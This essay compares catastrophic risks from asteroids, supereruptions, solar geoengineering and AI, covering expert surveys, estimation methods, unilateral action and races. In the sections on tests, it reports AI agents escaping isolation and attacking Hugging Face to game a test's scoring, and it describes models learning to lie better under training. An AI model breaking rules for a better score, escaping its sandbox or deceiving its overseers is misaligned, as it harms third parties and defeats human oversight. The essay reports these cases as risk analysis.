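Craters and telescope surveys show roughly how often asteroids of different sizes hit the Earth. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, give these averages:

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Area devastated |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 metres | 100 years | A city |
| About 300 metres | 100,000 years | A country |
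| About 3 kilometres | 10 million years | The whole world |

The chance of a 3-kilometre impact in an average century is therefore 100 in 10 million, or 0.001%. The impact frequencies that Willis and colleagues reproduce are uncertain by about a factor of two, which gives a range of roughly 0.0005% to 0.002%.

Astronomers can improve on this average by looking for the asteroids. They have found most of those wider than a kilometre whose orbits could bring them to the Earth, and none of these is a threat for the next century or so. If they had found nine in ten of the 3-kilometre asteroids, only the undiscovered tenth would still pose a risk, and the chance of an impact this century would fall to about 0.0001%. Comets account for less than 1% of the impact risk, but they are less predictable, and astronomers might discover one only months before it struck.

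A supereruption throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, about a hundred times as much as Pinatubo. One estimate that Willis and colleagues cite puts the average interval at 17,000 years, with a 95% range of 5,200 to 48,000. The chance of at least one in the next century is then

1 − exp(−100/17,000) ≈ 0.59%,

with a range of 0.2% to 1.9%. Earlier estimates of the interval ran as high as 714,000 years. They came down as researchers allowed for deposits that had eroded away or that nobody had found. Layers of sulphur in polar ice support the shorter interval. They point to three supereruptions between 60,000 and 9,000 years ago, and geologists have found the deposits of only one.

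Going by long-run averages, a supereruption this century is several hundred times as likely as an impact by a 3-kilometre asteroid. The death toll is much less certain than the frequency of the hazard. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption would kill hundreds of millions to billions of people, mostly through lost harvests, but they have low confidence in that estimate because little peer-reviewed work supports it.

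### What stands in for frequencies

Volcanoes also provide the closest natural analogue to stratospheric injection, and superintelligence has no natural analogue as close. Pinatubo showed that sulphur in the stratosphere cools the planet, but the 2022 eruption of the undersea volcano Hunga Tonga–Hunga Ha'apai showed how an analogue can mislead. It released about 2% as much sulphur as Pinatubo and may have cooled the planet by 0.004°C. It also increased the water vapour in the stratosphere by 10 to 15%. Because water vapour traps heat, some scientists feared a temporary warming of 0.035°C, nearly nine times the cooling. An analogue can show that an effect is possible and roughly how big it is, but it can't isolate the effect of sulphur when the volcano also releases other things, or show what decades of injection would do.

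With a climate model, scientists can compare the same planet with and without geoengineering, which nobody can do with the real one. How far they can trust the result depends on the question. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that a model only has to be adequate for its purpose, even if it isn't correct. Newton's mechanics, for example, is adequate for many purposes but not for describing electrons in an atom. Similarly, a climate model might be adequate for estimating how much sulphur would cool the planet by a degree, but not for predicting whether the monsoon would fail for a particular farmer in India. No climate model can predict which government would start a programme or how its neighbours would respond.

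Engineers use fault trees to study failures that are too rare to count. They start with the failure and work backwards through the events that could cause it, marking whether all of them have to happen or any one is enough. For a termination shock, the injections have to stop and nobody must restart them in time. War, a solar storm or a political decision could each stop them. Suppose that the yearly chances are 0.5%, 0.5% and 1%, and that one restart in ten fails. The yearly risk of a shock is then about

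2% × 0.1 = 0.2%.

The tree is useful even though the numbers are made up. Halving the chance of a failed restart would halve the risk, while protecting the aircraft perfectly against solar storms would remove only a quarter of it. But the tree leaves out any cause that nobody thought of, and this calculation treats the causes as independent of the restart, although a war could also prevent the restart. The four-premise argument about loss of control is a simple tree in which every premise has to be true. Its result doesn't include misuse or gradual disempowerment, which would need their own branches.

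Researchers can write scenarios without estimating probabilities. Willis and colleagues recommend such "storylines" when evidence is scarce, because planners can follow the chain of events, find places to interrupt it, and test whether their plans would work. Kasirzadeh's account of a blackout in 2040 is one example. A detailed story can mislead, however, because it feels more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told.

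Tests of existing AI systems are the most direct evidence available about AI. A model that breaks into a computer during a test is clearly able to, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may not have found the right instructions. Neither result shows what a much more capable successor would do.

### Asking experts

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs the largest surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 people gave in October 2023. All had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal. The researchers varied the wording of questions slightly between respondents to see how much it affected the answers.

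The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the wording of the three questions about extinction. The general one asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another added "within the next 100 years", and the third covered only disasters resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. All three combine extinction with disempowerment, so a researcher who expects people to live on comfortably without power could give the same answer as one who expects everybody to die.

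Willis and colleagues list earlier surveys, which asked about "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. The 2019 survey used a slightly different question from the others.

| Year of survey | Researchers who answered | Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Extremely bad | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | Extremely bad | 2% |
| 2022 | 559 | Extremely bad | 5% |
| 2023 | 1,321 | Extinction or disempowerment | 5% |
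| 2024 | 1,489, all three questions | Extinction or disempowerment | 10% |

AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The jump in the median exaggerates the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can move from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its mind. The mean for the general question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. It is far above the median because some researchers gave very high numbers.

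AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey, and about one person in ten replied. If none of the people who did not reply would have given 10% or more, the true share would be about 5% instead of 51%. That assumption is extreme, and Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. But they did not know what the people who did not reply thought about extinction, so they could not check whether opinion on it affected who responded. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) includes the letter in which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom warned invitees to an earlier survey that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

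Estimates of AI risk depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% among people who came to a talk on the subject at Harvard. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey in which three-quarters of respondents, many of them junior AI professionals, gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend such talks and to take jobs in AI safety, which may raise these estimates. But ignorance may lower other estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many skilled AI researchers know little about the basic concepts of AI safety.

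The wording of a question matters too. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, according to a comment on the forum post *Introducing LEAP*. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, which it had to correct because a panellist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and 77% something slower, would think rapid progress very unlikely.

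A study can also set a lower threshold for "catastrophic" than readers expect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about an eight-hundredth of the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, and a financial loss could count as catastrophic even if nobody died.

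Individual estimates vary even more and often come with different conditions. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects several from people who work or have worked at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if governments did not regulate AI and companies did not slow down together. If the risk is the same each year, Hubinger's minimum is about 1% a year and Williams's figure about 33%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period, so his estimate has no annual equivalent.

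Such conditions easily get lost. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly reports Hubinger's ten-year period, but the summary above the article uses "this decade", which leaves only about four years.

Repeating a number also doesn't make it better evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. The models had probably learned from published polls, so their agreement with the experts adds almost no evidence.

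Solar geoengineering has no comparably well-known survey of catastrophe probabilities. A useful survey question would have to state how much warming the programme masks, how many countries could run it, and whether emissions are falling. Without those details, two experts who agree about the risks of any given programme could still give different answers, because one might picture a cautious programme that masks half a degree of warming and the other a reckless attempt to mask 4°C.

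The AI surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers, but poor evidence of how likely extinction is. Nobody can check whether people who say 10% are right one time in ten, and Grace and colleagues point out that AI expertise is not the same as forecasting skill.

### Where RAND declines to give a number

The American government asked RAND to assess six threats over the next 30 years, after Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring such an assessment. Willis and colleagues summarised them as follows:

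| Threat | Risk over the next decade | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | Steady | About 1 in 15,000 a year for a supereruption |
| Asteroids and comets | Steady or falling | From once a century to once in 10 million years, by size |
| Climate change | Rising | Under 1% for warming above 4°C |
| Pandemics | Rising | No single figure |
| Nuclear war | Rising | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% |
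| AI | Apparently rising, by an unclear amount | No figure |

Solar geoengineering appears only as a possible remedy. Willis and colleagues list it among the experimental ways to limit climate change.

They give two main reasons for not basing the assessment on probabilities. The evidence on several of the threats is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, even one from a careful survey. The threats also arise in such different ways that ranking them by a single number would hide more than it revealed. For example, the 1 in 15,000 figure for a supereruption is based on evidence from rocks and ice, whereas a similar figure for AI would be based on opinions.

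Willis and colleagues call the risk from AI "deeply uncertain", which means that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how its causes work, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. They consider the likelihood of an AI takeover over a hundred years unknowable. In 2024, they saw no compelling evidence that one could happen within the next 30 years. These judgments do not mean that the risk is low, because, as they warn in a note on their confidence ratings, low confidence is not the same as low probability.

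A very uncertain risk can still deserve high priority. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* compares AI with solar storms, supervolcanoes and pandemics, and finds AI both the hardest to predict and probably the most dangerous. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20% should act on the average, about 10%. That is far above the 0.6% for a supereruption, although the supereruption estimate is much better founded.

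*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the demand for better numbers with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch, although they had no large set of trials to support their warning. Decisions about risk often depend on probabilities that experts estimate by judgement, which are imprecise and disputed, and waiting for better estimates is also a decision. This argument works well against anyone who would ignore AI until its risk can be measured, but less well against Willis and colleagues, who decline to give a number but still recommend action.

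### When the argument itself might be wrong

Suppose that a careful report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody should simply adopt this number, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Say there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Then

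P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The chance that the report contains a serious mistake may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so serious mistakes must be more common than retractions.

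A mistake could be in the background theory, in the model that applies it to the case, or in the calculations. Calculations go wrong more often than one might hope. In hospitals, where a mistake can kill, about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. If each simple step in a calculation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a calculation with a hundred steps has almost a 10% chance of containing at least one error.

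Ord and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake could also mean the true risk is lower than the report's figure, but a figure of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. For very high estimates, allowing for error lowers the overall probability. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, gives a 99% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. If his argument had a one-in-ten chance of being flawed, and the risk were 5% in that case, the overall probability would be about 90%. For an estimate near 10%, a small chance of error makes little difference in either direction.

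Reassurance is still possible, because a second argument that is independent of the first would greatly reduce the danger of a mistake. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in a million, and the risk in the example would fall to about two in a billion.

In one real case, some people feared that the particle collider near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, a decimal point followed by at least 40 zeros. No human argument is that reliable, but that doesn't mean the collider was dangerous. The weakest number in the formula is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because there is usually no evidence for it. In the example above, if that chance were one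 in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the answer would stay at about one in a billion.

The formula gives reason to be careful with words such as "negligible" when discussing geoengineering. Tang and Kemp apply that word to a small, well-coordinated programme. The chemistry behind their judgement is well tested, but the assumption that the programme stays small and coordinated is much more likely to be wrong. An AI company that argues its model poses very little risk faces a similar problem, because its argument depends on tests that the model might have influenced.

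### What a small test cannot show

Even an outdoor geoengineering trial that released 1,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide would cool the planet by about 0.0002°C. The global average temperature naturally varies by around a tenth of a degree from year to year, so nobody could detect the cooling.

Such a trial could still show whether a nozzle produces droplets of the right size, which would improve the models. But operators would have to inject nearly as much sulphur as a full programme, for nearly as long, to learn how fresh sulphur behaves in a thick layer built up over years, or how that layer affects the monsoon. They could increase the amount slowly and watch for harm, but any harm that only a thick layer causes would appear late, when stopping had become more dangerous.

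AI systems can also behave differently at scale. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing a single agent could not have revealed that they would cooperate. Even simple software can hide such problems. Ord and colleagues mention a basic search routine in the programming language Java whose flaw went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

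More powerful AI systems are also difficult to study because researchers may learn little about them from harmless tests of weaker models, and testing the powerful systems realistically might cause harm.

### How studying a danger can change it

An asteroid follows the same orbit whether or not anyone is watching. People and AI systems may act differently because somebody is studying them.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit it, so the test created much of their motive. The test showed that the agents could carry out such an attack and would break rules for a better score, but it is a doubtful guide to what they would do when they are not being scored.

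Training can also distort the evidence in a way that is harder to notice. Willis and colleagues warn that punishing an AI system for lying may teach it to lie better, because trainers can punish only the lies they catch. Suppose they catch 20 lies in a test and, after more training, only 2. If they catch a fifth of all lies both times, the model has gone from 100 lies to 10. But the test results would be the same if the model still told 100 lies and had learned to lie so well that trainers caught only one in fifty.

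Unlike the chance of a volcanic eruption, these risks can also change when people respond to research about them. Williams's 70% assumes that governments do not regulate AI, but alarming forecasts are one reason they might. If they did, and no catastrophe followed, nobody would learn whether his estimate had been right. For geoengineering, a series of reassuring results could encourage governments to plan a larger programme than scientists had studied, or to cut emissions more slowly.

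### Whose assumptions?

When there is this little evidence, researchers' assumptions matter more. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that existential risk research has taken many of its assumptions from a small and unusual group. Both worked in the field at the time, at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge.

"Democratising Risk" calls the most influential outlook in existential risk studies the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs: that technologically enhanced successors to humans could have far better lives than ours, that it is right to maximise total well-being, and that effects on the distant future usually matter most. Few people hold all three. In one survey the paper cites, less than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the second belief. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association,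 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties.

A few wealthy donors also strongly influence what the field studies. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, although not all of it concerned existential risk. That is more than the total for all solar geoengineering research through the end of 2024 in the earlier edition of SRM360's tracker. A long literature on AI catastrophe may therefore partly reflect where the money went.

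Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how a catastrophe could happen from the ethics of human extinction. They also want a wider range of people in the field and more public deliberation about its recommendations. They worry that a small group convinced that the whole future is at stake could justify dangerous emergency measures.

Defenders of the field can answer that an unpopular belief may still be true. Cremer and Kemp accept this, but argue that relying on a single unusual outlook is risky when nobody knows which outlook is right. Defenders can also reply that people don't need a theory about the distant future to care about a disaster that kills 800 million people now. Willis and colleagues designed their assessment to be acceptable to people with different ethical views, and looked at damage to ecosystems, societies and human capabilities as well as deaths. The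 surveys of AI researchers show that concern about AI extends well beyond the field, though people who publish at AI conferences are not representative of humanity either.

These replies work well for questions of fact but less well for deciding what counts as a catastrophe. Ozone chemistry does not depend on the chemist's views about the distant future or on a public vote. But as Cremer and Kemp read him, Bostrom counts any permanent failure to reach the highest feasible level of technology as an existential catastrophe, even if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. In Baum's example, never launching the AI gave humanity a 40% chance of survival. If reaching that level of technology required superintelligence, the same choice would be certain to end in existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and no experiment could show which standard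 is right.

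## When one actor can decide for everyone

One actor may act before people settle their disagreement about what counts as a catastrophe. A single government could start cooling the planet, and a single company could publish an AI model that it can never take back. Natural hazards differ because nobody decides to start them. A country that deflected an asteroid on its own would protect everyone, although a failed attempt might move the impact from one country to another.

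An actor might endanger everyone else because it wants an outcome that they don't (the free-driver problem), because it misjudges the consequences (the unilateralist's curse), or because it fears that a rival will act first (a race). These problems are easy to confuse but need different remedies. Better information can correct a misjudgement, for example, but does little about a conflict of aims.

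### The free driver

Countries tend to cut their emissions too little because each pays for its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. The economist Martin Weitzman pointed out that geoengineering could have the opposite problem, which he called the free-driver problem. If a single country can afford to cool the whole planet, the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature for everyone.

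Suppose country A wants 0.5°C of cooling, B wants 1°C and C wants 2°C. If A and B provided 1°C between them, C would add another degree, bringing the total to 2°C. A and B could not lower the total by injecting less, because C would make up the difference.

To compare outcomes, let each country's loss be the square of the gap between the cooling it wants and the cooling it gets:

| Cooling | A's loss | B's loss | C's loss | Total |
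|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C (C decides) | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 3.25 |
| 1.17°C (the average wish) | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 1.17 |
| 1°C (the middle wish) | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

The average gives the smallest possible total loss, a little over a third of the loss when C decides. (The average and its total loss are both 1.17 by coincidence.) Squaring the gaps treats large ones as much more harmful than small ones, and the total counts the three countries equally, whatever their populations.

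The result also depends on the cooling being cheap. If each degree costs C an amount c, in the same units as the losses, C stops at

x = 2 − c/2,

where a little more cooling would cost as much as it was worth. At c = 0, C chooses 2°C. At c = 3 it chooses 0.5°C, which is less than the average wish, so a costly technology brings back the familiar problem of everyone doing too little. By the earlier estimate of about $16 billion a year for one degree, c would be close to zero for a large economy.

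### Who could be the driver, and who could stop it

Few actors could keep a solar geoengineering programme going. *Private companies have raised millions to block the sun*, a Washington Post article by Rivero, reports that the American start-up Make Sunsets released just over 240 pounds of sulphur dioxide from balloons in the year it covers. Cooling the planet by one degree would take almost 50 million times as much every year. The economist Gernot Wagner told the newspaper that this would require thousands of flights a year by special planes, and governments willing at least to tolerate them. He added that even someone with hundreds of billions of dollars would eventually run out of money. At $16 billion a year, a fortune of $200 billion would last less than 13 years.

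In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner explore whether nonstate actors could cool the planet with many small balloons instead of planes. Somebody would still have to supply millions of tonnes of material a year, and governments could act against the suppliers.

Large states, or groups of smaller ones, are therefore the most likely to drive deployment. Möller and Young (2026), in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, point out that the United States has military bases and airstrips around the world, and could launch from almost anywhere without other countries' cooperation. They think China's investments in foreign transport infrastructure might soon put it in a similar position. A 2021 US National Intelligence Estimate, quoted by The Wire China (2022), described an "increasing chance" that countries would test and deploy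 large-scale solar geoengineering unilaterally.

Other countries could bargain with the driver. In the example, moving from 2°C to the average would reduce A and B's combined losses by 2.78 and increase C's by only 0.69. A and B could pay C an amount between those figures to hold back, or threaten trade sanctions that would leave it more than 0.69 worse off. But either A or B would gain enough to make the payment alone, so each might wait for the other to pay. C would also have a reason to exaggerate, since it could ask for more in return for holding back if it claimed to want 3°C.

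They might also try to undo the cooling. Parker (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, distinguishes between countering it with a warming agent and physically disrupting it. Suppose A releases a gas that adds 1°C of warming. If C has enough aircraft, it can inject enough to cool the planet by 3°C and still get the 2°C of cooling it wanted. A has only made the programme more expensive and more dangerous, because 3°C of warming would now return if C's fleet broke down before A's gas had cleared. Threatening counter-measures would be more useful than carrying them out, if C believed the threat and wanted to avoid the extra cost.

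All this assumes that each country has a preferred temperature. *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* criticises game-theory studies for supposing that countries would use geoengineering for the sake of the climate, when they might want national security or commercial advantage. Möller and Young cite a British think tank's suggestion that Russia might be interested in deploying it just to cause disruption. They also reject the common view that it would make a poor weapon because nobody can aim it. States already use access to uranium enrichment technology to pressure one another, and a threat to start or withhold geoengineering could work the same way.

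This widens the meaning of "weapon" a good deal, but the point about threats is sound. That point also weakens the case for bargaining, because a government that wants leverage may not want to compromise on temperature.

### Two programmes that ignore each other

Most models of solar geoengineering assume that governments would reach some kind of global agreement before anyone deployed it, according to *How SRM Intersects with Geopolitics and Security*. Määttänen, Ravetta and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Idealized modeling of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment scenarios with two non-cooperative actors*. They connected a very simple climate model to two automatic controllers, each representing a government. Once a year, each controller compared the temperature or the Indian monsoon with its own target and adjusted its aerosol injections. Neither had any information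 about the other's actions.

| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| One actor cools the northern hemisphere | It reaches its target in about 20 years, but monsoon rain falls by 7% |
| Each actor cools its own hemisphere | Both reach their targets within about 10 years, and the monsoon is unchanged |
| Both inject at the equator to cool the globe | They reach the target, but monsoon rain falls by 2.2% |
| One cools the north, and 30 years later the other injects in the south to restore the monsoon | Both reach their targets |
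| Both cool the globe but take turns stopping for ten years | The planet stays about 1°C too warm |
| Each cools its own hemisphere but stops for five years after overshooting by more than 0.1°C | Temperatures swing by nearly 1°C and average about 0.5°C too warm |

In another run, one actor stopped injecting for 20 years in the middle of the programme. The other increased its injections to the maximum, which kept the planet within about 0.5°C of the target. This supports Parker and Irvine's argument that a second complete system could prevent most of a termination shock. When the first actor resumed, it injected less than before and left the other to do most of the injecting.

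These results suggest that a lack of coordination does less harm than a lack of persistence. But the actors' aims were compatible, since neither wanted the planet warmer than the other did. Even the actor that cared only about the monsoon could get what it wanted by injecting more. A country that suffers because the planet is too cold cannot solve its problem that way, so the simulation leaves out the central conflict of the free-driver problem. It does include an accidental version, because the second actor had no temperature target but had to cool the southern hemisphere as much as the first had cooled the northern one to repair the monsoon.

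The controllers also never retaliated or changed their targets. Määttänen and colleagues describe the scenarios as highly idealised, and the actors stopped and started by simple rules meant to imitate changes of government or public opinion. The simulation is therefore better evidence about how the climate would respond to such behaviour than about how governments would behave.

### The unilateralist's curse

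A harmful act can also happen when everyone wants the same thing. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that five governments all want what is best for the world, and that starting a particular geoengineering programme would do more harm than good. Each government studies the question separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the programme would be beneficial. Any of them can start it alone, so the chance that somebody does is

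1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With ten governments, the chance is 65%, even though the original five are no less careful than before. The decision effectively belongs to the most optimistic government, and a larger group is more likely to include one that is badly wrong.

The calculation assumes the five actors make mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same study and always reached the same conclusion, the chance would fall to 10%. If they did so half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25%.

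Shared judgements, however, make agreement much less useful as a safeguard. Suppose nobody may act unless at least three of the five governments are in favour. If they judge independently, the chance of a harmful start drops from 41% to about 0.9%. If they all rely on the same study, it stays at 10%, because they would all make the same mistake. Real governments would probably fall in between, since they would read many of the same climate assessments but get advice from different people.

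Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that an actor should sometimes hold back even when it thinks acting would be right. If four equally well-informed governments have decided against a programme, a fifth that favours it should take their decisions as evidence that its own judgement is wrong. But holding back can also block a beneficial programme. If each of the five governments independently had a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting such a programme, a rule that required all five to agree would block it 41% of the time.

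Lone actors have already carried out small experiments in climate intervention. Prospect's *Scientists want to block out the sun. How worried should we be?* (2025) reports that the American businessman Russ George dumped 100 tons of iron sulphate into the sea off Canada in 2012, hoping to grow algae that would absorb carbon dioxide. In 2022 Luke Iseman, the founder of Make Sunsets, released a balloon filled with sulphur particles in Mexico. Both projects were far too small to change the climate. They show that general disapproval does not stop everyone, but both men had commercial interests, so neither case is purely a well-meant misjudgement.

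### Races

In a race, an actor hurries because it fears a rival will finish first. It may judge the danger correctly and even wish nobody would build the technology.

Suppose that two companies are trying to build a very powerful AI, and each can be careful or fast. A fast company always beats a careful one, and two companies at the same speed have an equal chance of winning. The winner's system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner was careful and a 10% chance if it was fast. Each company values winning safely at 100, losing safely at 0 and a catastrophe at −100. Its average result is then:

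| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 48.5 | −10 |
| Company is fast | 80 | 35 |

Each company does better by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hurry and end up with 35 instead of 48.5, and everyone else faces ten times the risk.

If each company fears a catastrophe more and counts it as −1,000, being careful becomes the better choice against a careful rival (39.5, compared with −10 for being fast). Against a fast rival, being fast is still better (−55, compared with −100 for being careful), because a company that falls behind faces nearly the same danger and gives up its chance of winning. Two companies that fear a catastrophe this much could therefore still race if neither trusted the other to slow down. The example assumes that only the winner's system is dangerous. If a second fast company added to the risk, each would have more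 reason to hold back.

More information about rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the example with the greater fear, a company that could see its rival being careful would be careful too. But Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in a mathematical model of an AI race that the danger can increase as teams learn more about one another's progress. A team that discovers it is slightly behind, for instance, has a reason to be less careful.

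### A failed negotiation in London

An exercise at Queen Mary University of London illustrated that mistaken suspicions can also start a race. Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), a Polish account based on a report in Wired, describes how scientists, international relations experts, military officers and former officials negotiated over solar geoengineering. They played the American and Chinese governments, campaign groups, indigenous peoples and technology companies, in rounds set in the present, 2027 and 2028.

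In the first round, the American and Chinese players rejected any rules that might limit their own research or give the other side an advantage. The players abandoned the talks after news of suspicious research flights led to accusations. Some of the suspicions were unfounded in the scenario, but the delegations left convinced that their rivals were running secret programmes.

Reports of climate disasters made little difference in later rounds, and the players often ignored expert evidence about the effects of geoengineering. A fictional campaign group with fossil fuel industry funding obstructed cooperation while claiming to support independent research. The last round ended without agreement. Chip.pl's headline says that the simulation led to war, but the article describes only failed talks.

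The exercise is weak evidence about how often real negotiations would fail, because it included suspicious flights and a hidden saboteur, which were likely to make the talks harder. Many war games look for a winning strategy, but *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026) explains that the organisers wanted to study decisions in unfavourable conditions. The exercise came from a project led by Danielle Young and described in the University of Leeds' *Exploring Geopolitical Tipping Points and Climate Cooling Strategies*. She and Möller had also argued that research should start from rivalry between states.

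The persistence of false suspicions is more informative because it did not require either side to have a secret programme. Something similar happened in a game the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre ran for young climate leaders in New York. The Centre's blog post *Geoengineering* describes how one group was close to deciding against geoengineering until it noticed that another group was about to go ahead.

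Independent monitoring could help with this problem. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) argues that knowing who is doing what in the atmosphere would be useful to both supporters and opponents of geoengineering. Monitoring would not help if governments already understood one another's plans but wanted different things.

### Which model fits which technology

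Peterson and Nicholson (2026), in *When Governance Lags*, use AI as a source of lessons for solar geoengineering, but warn that no analogy is perfect. For decisions by a single actor, the two technologies differ in several ways:

| | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars a year for a large programme, for as long as it runs | Billions of dollars to develop a leading model, but very little to copy it |
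| Capable actors | A few large states, or coalitions of smaller ones | A handful of companies and their governments, with others following |
| Visibility | A large fleet would be very hard to hide | Data centres are visible, but often only the developer knows what its newest model can do |
| Gain from being first | Small for the climate, possibly larger for influence | Potentially enormous |

The free-driver problem fits geoengineering best. One large state could pay for the cooling, everyone would feel it, and countries have good reasons to want different amounts. They have less reason to race to deploy it, because the first country to cool the planet cannot keep the cooling for itself or stop another from adding more. A race to develop the technology is more plausible. The Centre for Future Generations thinks that states without technical expertise may negotiate from a weaker position.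 Möller and Young report that American legislators have often asked whether rival powers are researching geoengineering, rather than whether it would help the climate.

AI development is more plausibly a race than solar geoengineering is. The first company to build a much more capable system might win most of the market, use the system to improve its successor, or give its government a military advantage. Bengio and colleagues warn that competition weakens safeguards, and Marcus Williams's and Paul Christiano's estimates rest on assumptions about pace. This suggests that people close to the industry see its speed as a collective problem. It doesn't measure how much safety work competition has prevented, because we don't know what the same companies would have done without rivals.

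Something like free driving can also happen with AI, because whoever accepts the most danger exposes everyone to it. Suppose three companies release models with a 0.1%, a 1% and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Everyone faces at least a 5% risk. If the risks are independent, the total is about 6%, so the two more careful companies add to the danger but cannot reduce the largest part of it.

The unilateralist's curse could apply to either technology, but a mistake with AI may be harder to reverse. A government could safely stop a small geoengineering programme that it had wrongly started, but a company that published a dangerous model's weights could not recall the copies. AI companies also have to decide whether to release each new generation of models. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly releasing a dangerous model in each generation, the chance of at least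 one such release over three generations would be 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%.

States might try to stop a reckless AI project, just as they might try to undo unwanted cooling. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states deter rivals from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage their projects. A government would then have to judge a rival's progress from outside, and could mistakenly attack a project that posed no threat.

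## How prevention, law and oversight differ from preparing for natural disasters

Governments usually restrain dangerous projects with laws, inspections and treaties, and use sabotage only as a last resort. Laws and treaties cannot prevent a natural disaster such as a volcanic eruption. Governments' efforts to protect people from asteroids show most clearly how dealing with a natural hazard differs from dealing with a human-made one.

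### Defence against asteroids

Planetary defence means protecting the Earth from asteroids and comets. Astronomers look for dangerous objects and warn the countries in their path. If there is time, a spacecraft deflects the object. If not, governments evacuate people and help survivors recover.

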